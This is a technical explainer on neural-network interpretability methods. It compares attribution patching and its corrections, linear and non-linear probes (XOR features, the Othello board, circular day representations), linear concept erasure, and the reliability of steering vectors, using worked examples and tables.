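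### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that corrections based on the patched component's own curvature fail because most of the error comes from later layers. For neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function, f″(z), with the curvature of the network's output as a function of the neuron's input z. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two hardly correlated (r = 0.04). Using f″(z) in the correction gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

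This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If the output is G(f(z)), where G stands for everything after the neuron, the chain rule gives its second derivative as

G′f″ + G″(f′)².

The neuron's own curvature, f″, is multiplied by G′, the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. This slope varies from neuron to neuron, so f″ alone could correlate poorly with the total even if later layers were linear.

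Replacing a neuron's value just before its activation function has the same effect on the output as replacing it just after. But in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, which suggests that most of the 35.4% error came from the neuron's own activation function. The second-order correction reduced that error only to 15.6%. Taking the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, was more accurate than the correction and took less compute. The argument about later layers is stronger for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patch each head's output, which comes after the softmax.

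### One step and five steps

The main comparison covers fourteen combinations of model and task, drawn from three tasks. In *indirect object identification*, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the *greater-than* task, it completes the end year of a war that began in a given year. In the third task, it completes factual statements. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

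| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
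| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

Zhang and Wang write that one step reduces this error by 72–90% for attention heads. The reduction is that large in only one of the fourteen combinations, Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, and it is 34% for GPT-2 on indirect objects. The 72–90% range instead matches their results for the median error over all heads. Most heads already have small errors before the correction, so the median is a poor measure of the error for the few heads that matter most.

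In Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error on indirect objects. Zhang and Wang explain that the correction overshoots because the replaced activations are too far apart for a single expansion. Five steps brought the error slightly below its starting value. If the error had shrunk as fast as the bound, it would have fallen from 47.48% to about 2%.

Integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on the same task their error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Some of the remaining error probably comes from something other than the curvature these methods correct. The same may be true of the factual tasks, where every method leaves large errors.

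The correction can still change which components a researcher finds. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated words, which helps the model output the correct name. Its true effect on the indirect object task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. Across the top 20 heads, the correction makes little practical difference, since attribution patching finds 19 of them without it and all 20 with it.

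### Patching the running example

We can apply these formulas to f(x) = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄x₅, replacing an all-zero input with (1, 2, 1, 1, 1). At zero, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other coordinate. The Hessian's only non-zero entry there is ∂²f/∂x₂² = 2, so the second-order term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4.

| Replacement | True effect | First order | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
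| x₂ from 0 to 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₃, x₄ and x₅ from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The second-order term fully recovers the symmetric effect of x₂. But if we patch x₂ alone, the first-order estimate in the denominator of the reliability score is zero, so the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat it as infinite, which correctly flags x₂ but also flags irrelevant coordinates such as x₆, whose first-order estimate is also zero. The size of ½δᵀHδ is a better measure in such cases, since it is 4 for x₂ and 0 for x₆.

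The first- and second-order estimates both miss the triple product, because its first and second derivatives are all zero at the starting point. Taking several steps recovers most of it, because the second step starts where the factors are no longer zero. With K steps, the estimate for the product is 1 − 1/K², so the total estimate is 5.75 with two steps and 5.96 with five.

Exact patching can also miss the product, depending on the direction of patching. If we start from zero and change one coordinate at a time, x₃, x₄ and x₅ each have no effect. If we start from (1, 2, 1, 1, 1) and set one coordinate at a time to zero, which is occlusion, each of the three lowers the output by 1. In this direction, the first-order estimate is gradient times input, which overstates the effect of x₂, and the second-order term corrects this.

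### The cost of separate corrections

Correcting each component separately requires one Hessian-vector product per component. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that moves all components at once, computes a single product, and assigns each component its part of the result. For component i, that part is δᵢ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …), which includes its interactions with all the others. The correction for patching i alone involves only the Hᵢᵢ term.

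In the running example, the shortcut can make a correct estimate wrong. Starting from (1, 2, 1, 1, 1), setting x₃ to zero lowers the output by 1, and the first-order estimate is exactly −1 because the function is linear in x₃. But the shortcut includes x₃'s interactions with x₄ and x₅, so it adds a correction of ½ · (−1) · (−1 − 1) = 1, which changes the estimate to zero.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured such interactions between the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task. For a typical head, the square root of the sum of its squared interactions with other heads was 77 times its own curvature. Interactions of opposite sign may partly cancel in the shortcut, but what remains can easily be much larger than the term the shortcut is meant to estimate.

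Separate Hessian-vector products avoid the problem but are slow to compute. In Qwen3-8B, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, because the measurements can run in batches. For a single component, patching it and measuring the effect is therefore faster than correcting its estimate.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also developed the second-order correction, propose Guided-AP, which measures some neurons exactly and uses their errors to correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on the fact that, on a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP first measures 64 neurons in a layer, chosen to cover small and large estimates equally. It adds the median of their errors to the estimates for all the other neurons, then measures the 192 unsampled neurons with the largest estimates.

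The table gives results for indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
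| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

Five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring the whole layer exactly. It was about as accurate as measuring the neurons with the largest estimates, so most of the remaining error must come from the thousands of neurons whose estimates neither method changed. Guided-AP reduces this error by shifting all of them at once. Across three tasks, it had 17% to 26% less error on Gemma-2-9B and 14% to 18% less on Qwen3-32B than measuring the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

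The shift works only if the sample is representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

They also corrected average effects over many prompts, using each attention head's average error on earlier prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual statements in two Qwen models. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. Where the correction helped, they project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used.

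This second approach works well for a symmetric effect. When x₂ changes by δ, the first-order estimate of the change in x₂² is too low by δ², whatever the starting point, so the error has the same sign on every prompt. Guided-AP would probably miss this error on a single prompt. If we patch the ten coordinates of the running example one at a time from zero, only x₂ has an error, so the median error is zero. The estimate for x₂ is also zero, so the method would measure x₂ only if it happened to be in the initial sample.

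## Linear probes and concept erasure

A probe tests what an observer can read from an activation, whereas attribution patching estimates the activation's effect on the output. Most probes are linear, so they miss symmetric responses, as linear regression does. Non-linear probes can find these responses, but they make it harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the information.

### Training a probe

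To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activation x at one layer and position for each input, and fits a function that predicts the label y from x. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes the score w·x + c, where w is the *weight vector* and c is a constant. The researcher fits w and c by least squares or logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on inputs held back from training, and usually repeats the procedure for every layer.

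An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so with a few thousand examples many weight vectors can fit the training data perfectly. Most researchers therefore penalise large weights. If the rows of X are the centred activations and y lists the centred labels, least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖² gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With plenty of data and no penalty, this is the regression slope Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y).

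The probe's score rises fastest along its weight vector w and stays the same when an activation moves at right angles to w. The vector therefore describes how to read the property from an activation. When the property changes, activations can move in a quite different direction, as a later example shows.

A *quadratic probe* adds a weight for the square of each coordinate and for the product of each pair. A *cubic probe* also adds a weight for each product of three coordinates. The table applies them to the running example, with x₁ to x₁₀ as the activation and f(x) = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄x₅ as the label.

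| Probe | Variance of f explained | Weights for 10 coordinates | Weights for 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 11 | 4,097 |
| Quadratic | 75% | 66 | 8.4 million |
| Cubic | 100% | 286 | 11.5 billion |

The linear probe captures the x₁ term of f, the quadratic probe adds x₂², and the cubic probe adds the triple product. But a full cubic probe is impossible to fit to a language model's activations, and a full quadratic probe is rarely practical.

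The usual alternative is an *MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe*, a small neural network with one hidden layer. With 64 hidden units and 4,096 inputs, it has about 262,000 weights. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function, including f. Recursive feature machines, described earlier, are another kind of non-linear probe.

### Two features and their product

The simplest label that defeats a linear probe is the product of two signs. Suppose that an activation holds two features, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of each other, on two perpendicular directions u and v:

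x = au + bv.

The label is ab, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. This is XOR up to a change of sign. The four possible activations are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label.

The covariance between the label and the first feature is E[ab · a] = E[b] = 0, and the same holds for the second feature, so least squares gives every direction a weight of zero. Logistic regression does too, because x and −x have the same label, so both probes perform at chance. A quadratic probe can compute (u·x)(v·x) = ab and make no errors.

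Chance accuracy on XOR is 50%, but a line that cuts off one corner of the square classifies three of the four corners correctly. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence that the network computed the product.

A linear probe can succeed if the network has already multiplied the features and written the result on a third perpendicular direction, w:

x = au + bv + c·ab·w.

The projection on w is then c times the label. The size of c determines how strongly the network represents the product compared with the two features.

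### XOR directions in a language model

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) tested whether a network linearly represents a combination of two features even when it has no obvious use for that combination. Marks took statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. The probes predicted with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

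Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". A linear probe could no longer detect "not", but one could still detect its XOR with "Alice". When he shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because those depend only on which words appear, but the XOR probe's accuracy was no better than 75%. The linear representation of the XOR therefore came from something the model had learned.

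It is unclear how general the result is. The main experiment used about 2,400 training statements, fewer than the 5,120 numbers in each activation, and all the statements followed a few templates. One reader ran a similar test on a different model with product reviews and reported over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, though with low confidence in the result. Others found that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

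If language models represent many products, probes could fail on new data. Suppose we train a probe for a using only inputs with b = −1. The activation is then a(u − cw) − v, so a and the product are indistinguishable. If noise is equal in all directions, the probe learns the direction u − cw and gives the score a(1 + c²). On inputs with b = +1, the same probe gives a(1 − c²). If c = 1, this score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If c is above 1, its predictions are reversed.

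In practice, linear probes often generalize reasonably well to new data. A reply to the post suggested that this is because the basic features are stronger than their products. With c = 0.5, the score falls from 1.25a to 0.75a, which makes the probe more sensitive to noise but leaves the sign correct. The activations supported this explanation, since "not" lay along the direction of largest variance and "Alice" along the third largest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

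The exception also fits this explanation. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, but one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. The product of truth and negation is useful because it indicates whether the city really is in the named country, before "not" reverses the answer. A model may therefore represent that product strongly, which would make c large in this case.

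### Why probes still generalise

A toy model shows how a product of two inputs can become readable without that particular product being useful to the network. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a one-layer network on 100 on–off inputs, with only three on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. Each neuron gave every input a weight of roughly +0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern. The neurons therefore fall into four groups for any two inputs v₁ and v₂, depending on the weights they give them. The table shows each group's typical output, ignoring interference from the other 98 inputs.

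| v₁, v₂ | + for both | + for v₁ only | + for v₂ only | − for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so every function of v₁ and v₂ is a weighted sum of them. The weights 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 give XOR, while 4, 8/3, −4 and −8/3 give v₁ alone. The XOR weights are about 2.4 times as large overall, and Newgas argues that a penalty on large weights therefore makes a probe favour the plain feature.

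We can check this by training a probe for v₁ only on inputs with v₂ = 0, where v₁ and XOR are identical. The smallest weights that make the probe output 0 when v₁ = 0 and 1 when v₁ = 1 are 4, 4, −2 and −2, with a constant of −0.2. When v₂ = 1, this probe outputs 0.1 for v₁ = 0 and 0.8 for v₁ = 1, whereas a pure XOR probe would output 1 and 0. The trained probe's margin is smaller than before, but a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answers.

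This account of both findings is plausible but probably incomplete. Newgas found similar readouts when the first layer kept its random starting weights, which suggests that a random network could also make XOR readable, but the shuffled Llama model did not make it readable. Penalizing the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squares can also reverse the preference for the plain feature in some settings.

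### The Othello board

The best-known dispute about linear probes, over a network trained on Othello games, turned out to be a case of XOR. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and capture enemy discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions.

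Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly in every layer, while MLP probes were nearly perfect in the seventh. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes succeeded too.

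| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, trained network | Lowest error, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% | – |

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then mt is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so over a whole game the direction for m has almost no correlation with colour. An MLP probe can recover colour by multiplying m by t, which a linear probe can't do.

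The size of the linear error supports this explanation. About 53% of squares in the data are empty. A probe that always identified occupied squares correctly but picked their colour at random would be wrong on half of the other 47%, an error of 23.5%. The linear probes had errors of 20.4% to 23.1% on the network trained on random games, so they recovered little information about colour.

The labels "mine" and "theirs" suit the network because the rules are the same for both players. Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues added their probe directions to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

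The MLP probes found real information that linear probes had missed, and probes on a random network showed that the MLP probes were not computing the board state themselves. But it was wrong to infer from the linear probes' failure that the representation was non-linear, because they failed for only one choice of labels. The Othello network is also a counterexample to the idea that transformers represent the product of every pair of features along its own direction. If it had done so for m and t, a linear probe could have read colour.

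### Days of the week on a circle

Some features need more than one direction whatever labels we choose. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They found the circles by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder and examining the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into two independent features or into separate features that never occur together.

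Place day k at the angle 2πk/7, with Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, so that each activation has the coordinates (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear classifier can pick out any single day, because a straight line can cut any one point off a circle. But no direction puts the days in order. The best linear fit to the day's number explains 66% of its variance, and makes these predictions:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
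|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The probe places Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. The model represents the days as an exact circle, but a researcher who saw only the 66% figure might conclude that it represents them on a noisy scale.

The circle suits questions such as "Two days from Monday is", because adding days means rotating the point. If the day is at angle α and the shift is a rotation by β, the first coordinate of the answer is cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. This is a sum of products, so a linear probe can't read the answer from separate circles for the day and the shift. With a two-day week, the calculation would be XOR. Engels and colleagues also moved activations around the circle, and the models' answers changed as predicted.

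### Weights and patterns

Even when a linear probe works perfectly and nothing in the activations is curved, its weights can mislead. Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed this out in 2014 for brain recordings. Suppose that s is the signal we want, d is unrelated noise, and an activation has two coordinates:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d/10.

The second coordinate is a suppressor variable, like the background pixels in the image tests. Since x₁ − 10x₂ = s, the best probe has weights (1, −10) and recovers the signal exactly. Its weight on x₂, which contains only noise, is ten times as large in magnitude as its weight on x₁.

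The *pattern* is the direction in which the average activation moves as the signal changes. Here it is (1, 0), about 84 degrees from the weight vector. Multiplying the weights of a least-squares probe by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern, as in the earlier comparison of regression slopes with class means.

Even without noise, the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write an activation as a sum of features, each multiplied by its own *representation vector*. A *probe vector* reads one feature exactly only if it is perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the other features. For example, if "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), the probe vector for "cat"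 is (1, −0.75). This is perpendicular to the representation vector for "happy" but 37 degrees away from the one for "cat".

Garg and colleagues also proved that a network can store features linearly without making them linearly readable. Suppose there are m features and at most k are active at once. If a non-linear method may read them, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Reading all of them with linear probes takes roughly k² log m. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the non-linear method and quadruples those needed for linear probes. So a linear probe can fail because the features are too crowded, even if the network stores them by adding them together.

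Probe vectors can also be derived from a model of the activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) approximated the activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" by sums of products of a word vector and a vector for the word's role, such as subject or object. From the fitted vectors they computed a probe for each role that cancels the other roles. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones in several language models, although the approximation captured only somewhat over 60% of the variance in the activations. The products matter for the same reason as in the XOR case. A plain sum of word vectors and role vectors would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor", but a linear probe can tell the two sentences apart if each combination of word and role has its own direction.

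### Erasing a concept

If a probe can read a property such as gender from activations, a researcher may want to remove that property to stop later layers from using it or to see what changes without it. *Linear concept erasure* changes the activations so that no linear probe can read the property. For a yes-or-no property, giving both classes the same mean activation is enough.

For any linear probe and any convex loss, such as squared error or the loss in logistic regression, replacing the probe's scores in each class with their class average can't increase the expected loss. If both classes have the same mean activation, they also have the same average score, so the replacement is a constant. A probe that gives every input the same score can therefore do at least as well as any linear probe.

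In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which finds the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the mean squared distance that the activations move. Let μ be the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance matrix. For two classes, LEACE replaces x with

x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

A least-squares probe's weights point in the direction Σ⁻¹δ, and δ is the pattern. LEACE therefore uses the weights to measure the property and subtracts it along the pattern. In the example with signal and noise, this removes only the signal, leaving x₁ = d and x₂ = d/10. Removing the component along the weight vector would also change the noise.

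Differences in covariance between classes survive LEACE. For the earlier label that is true when |x₂| > 1, δ is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a quadratic probe can still read the label perfectly by checking whether x₂² is above 1. Marks also erased "not" linearly, by subtracting group means, and the XOR of "not" with "Alice" survived.

The guarantee also covers only the loss, not the accuracy. A linear classifier that outputs "true" whenever x₂ > 1 is right on 84% of inputs, compared with 68% for always outputting "false". Training with a convex loss won't find this classifier, but a later layer of the network could use the same threshold.

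For a numerical label, LEACE replaces δ with the covariance between the activation and the label. To erase f in the running example, LEACE sets x₁ to its mean of zero and leaves the other nine coordinates unchanged. A linear probe then explains none of the variance of f, but a quadratic probe still explains 50% and a cubic probe 75%.

Defeating quadratic probes as well requires the two classes to have equal covariance matrices. A single linear map can achieve this only by discarding directions. If the difference between the two matrices is invertible, the map must discard at least half of all dimensions. The network keeps most of its other information in the same activations, so this could destroy much of that information too. Even then, a cubic probe could find differences in the third moments.

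### How powerful a probe should be

Quadratic and MLP probes can find XOR features and symmetric labels, but researchers disagree about whether to use them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes both sides. A powerful probe might memorise its training data or compute the property itself from simpler information in the activations, so its success would reveal little about the network. But Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that a restricted probe underestimates how much information the activations contain.

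John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check whether a probe could be memorising its labels. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "walked" might always have label 7 and "jumped" always label 3, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

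*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used this measure to compare linear probes with 64-unit MLP probes across 25 language models and six languages. One task was to predict a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, and the other was to predict its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked".

| | Grammatical form | Dictionary form |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy in English | About 0.9–1.0 in all layers | 0.8–1.0 in early layers, then falling |
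| MLP accuracy | About the same | Slightly higher in most layers |
| Selectivity | 0.4–0.6 | Close to zero |
| More selective probe on average | Linear | Linear |

The MLP's small gains on dictionary forms came with larger gains on random labels, which suggests that the gains on dictionary forms were partly memorisation. The result for grammatical form is stronger, because a linear probe already predicts it almost perfectly and an MLP can improve on that only slightly.

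Selectivity is harder to interpret when a probe predicts dictionary forms. A word's spelling nearly determines its dictionary form, just as it determines the random label, so a probe that recognises individual words does well on both tasks. Its selectivity is then close to zero even though the activations identify the word. Selectivity also does not test whether a non-linear probe has found a product, such as colour in Othello. A network with random weights was the more informative control in that case.

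A linear probe can recover variables even from an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden coordinates through 256 random cosine waves and then through a small network with random weights. When that network had about 100 or more units, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, although only the probe had been trained. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough random non-linear functions can approximate almost any smooth function.

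They therefore propose three further tests. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the property can explain. *Spectral concentration* measures whether the directions of largest variance are linear functions of the property. The third test is to train the probe on one kind of data, such as images in one visual style, and evaluate it on another.

In networks with 1,024 units, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 with random weights, 0.78 after ordinary training and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. Linear probes were nearly perfect on all three. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network, but the properties tested were still far from explaining most of their variance.

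A direction can score low on these tests and still be important. In the XOR example with c = 0.5, the product accounts for 11% of the variance (0.25/2.25 = 0.11), yet a network could rely on it for every answer. In a real case from the Jacobian lens, a part of the activation with at most 10% of the variance accounted for most of the effect on the model's answers. All three tests are also linear, so a day's number would score poorly on them even if the activations formed a perfect circle. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for any property a network encodes along a curve.

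Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right family of probes from the principle that whether a property is readable shouldn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. If two networks with linear final layers always produce the same output scores, then under mild conditions their last activations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the final layer has constants. The coordinates of those activations are therefore arbitrary, so if the family contains a probe, it should also contain that probe applied after any such change of coordinates.

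One way to restrict probes is to require that the family be closed under changes of coordinates and form a vector space of finite dimension. The second condition keeps the family from fitting everything. The only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. A family containing squares of single coordinates but no products fails the first condition, because rotating the axes turns a square into a mixture of squares and products. A family containing sin x₁ can't meet both, because stretching an axis is a change of coordinates, so the family must also contain sin 2x₁, sin 3x₁ and so on, and these functions need infinitely many dimensions.

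Quadratic probes are the next step after linear ones. They are already used to study grammar, where *structural probes* measure how far apart two words are in a sentence's syntax tree by a squared distance between their activations. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates would need millions of weights, so Lee and Kondor use a linear probe plus a single product of two linear functions, which needs about 12,300. This probe can read XOR exactly. On a task about agreement between tokens, its probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than that of linear probes, across Pythia models of several sizes. The task favours this probe, because two ±1 values agree exactly when their product is +1.

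The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it appears. If the input coordinates change, an MLP with 64 hidden units can also be rewritten as another of the same size, because its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes these MLPs only because they don't form a vector space, as the sum of two may need 128 units. But the single-product probe that Lee and Kondor recommend in practice fails the same condition, because the sum of two such probes may need two products. The symmetry argument also applies strictly only to the last layer, while most probing studies use earlier ones.

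## Steering, ablation and patching along a direction

A probe only observes activations. To find out whether the network uses what a probe reads, researchers change an activation along a direction and let the later layers run. If x is the activation and v is the direction, there are three common ways to do this:

- *Steering* adds a fixed amount c of the direction, which gives x + cv.
- *Ablation* removes the projection, which gives x − (v·x)v.
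- *Patching along a direction* swaps the projection for its value on another input x′, which gives x + (v·x′ − v·x)v.

Steering, ablation and patching each add some multiple of a direction v to the activation and leave the rest of it unchanged, so any change in the output comes from how the later layers respond to v. If v is only correlated with something the network uses, the output stays the same. Researchers also run the network on the changed activation instead of estimating the effect from a gradient, so they can detect an effect even when the gradient at the original activation is zero.

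### The three interventions on the running example

The table shows how changing one coordinate affects f(x) = x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄x₅. The results for x₄ and x₅ are the same as for x₃.

| Change | Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add c | Mean | c | c² | 0 | 0 |
| Add c | Mean square | c² | 4c² + c⁴ | c² | 0 |
| Set to zero | Mean | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to zero | Mean square | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
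| Swap with another input | Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap with another input | Mean square | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Adding c to x₂ changes the output by 2c·x₂ + c². The first term averages to zero, so the mean change is c² whether we add or subtract c, as expected for a symmetric response. For x₁, reversing the step reverses the effect. The effect of changing x₂ also varies a lot across inputs. With c = 1, the output rises by 1 on average but falls for the 31% of inputs where x₂ is below −0.5.

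Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by x₂², or 1 on average. Setting x₃ to zero changes the output by −x₃x₄x₅, which has a mean of zero and a mean square of 1. The average signed change is therefore zero for x₃. It is also zero for x₁, whose positive and negative values cancel. Averaging the signed changes from ablation thus identifies only x₂, whereas averaging the gradient identifies only x₁.

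Zero is also an arbitrary reference point. If x₂ has mean 3, setting it to zero lowers the output by 10 on average, while setting it to its mean lowers the output by 1. Swapping avoids having to choose a reference point, because the new value always comes from a real input.

When the coordinates are independent, half the mean squared effect of swapping a coordinate equals the variance of the terms that contain it, which is 1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. Swaps also avoid two failures of the AGOP. They give the small, fast ripple in x₆ a weight of only 0.005, and because half of all swaps cross x₁ = 0, they detect a hard step there, which the gradient can't. If the coordinates are dependent, though, a swap can create combinations that don't occur in real inputs.

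### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

In the running example, the difference between the mean of the inputs with high f and the mean of those with low f points along x₁. Adding this vector raises f by the same amount on every input, so steering is perfectly reliable even though the vector accounts for only a quarter of the variance. So reliable steering is not evidence that a direction is the only one that matters.

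Steering is often unreliable in language models. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering vectors with a positive average effect still moved many answers the wrong way. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the vectors.

Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, each with 1,000 two-choice questions about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each of 250 questions, Braun recorded the layer 13 activation after the answer that shows the behaviour and after the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two activations, averaged over the 250 questions. Braun then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions, and measured how much the gap between the two answers'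 scores changed.

Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would steer well:

- *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector.
- *Separability* is the distance between the two classes along the steering direction, divided by the spread within each class.

Steering worked more reliably on datasets with higher values on either measure. Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. If steering worked well on a dataset with one vector, it tended to work well with the others.

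Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour, which may be non-linear. The two predictors are consistent with this explanation, but also with simpler ones. For example, a perfectly linear feature might shift every activation by the same vector of length 1. If each of the 4,096 coordinates of the difference also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average cosine similarity is only about 0.3. If half the questions in a dataset involve one linear feature and half involve another at right angles to it, the average similarity is at most 0.71. Separability is also low when a linear feature is weak.

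Both predictors also describe only the activations, not how later layers respond to them. In the running example, x₂ is a single coordinate, so its representation is as linear as possible. Steering along x₂ with c = 1 still lowers the output on 31% of inputs, because the function squares x₂.

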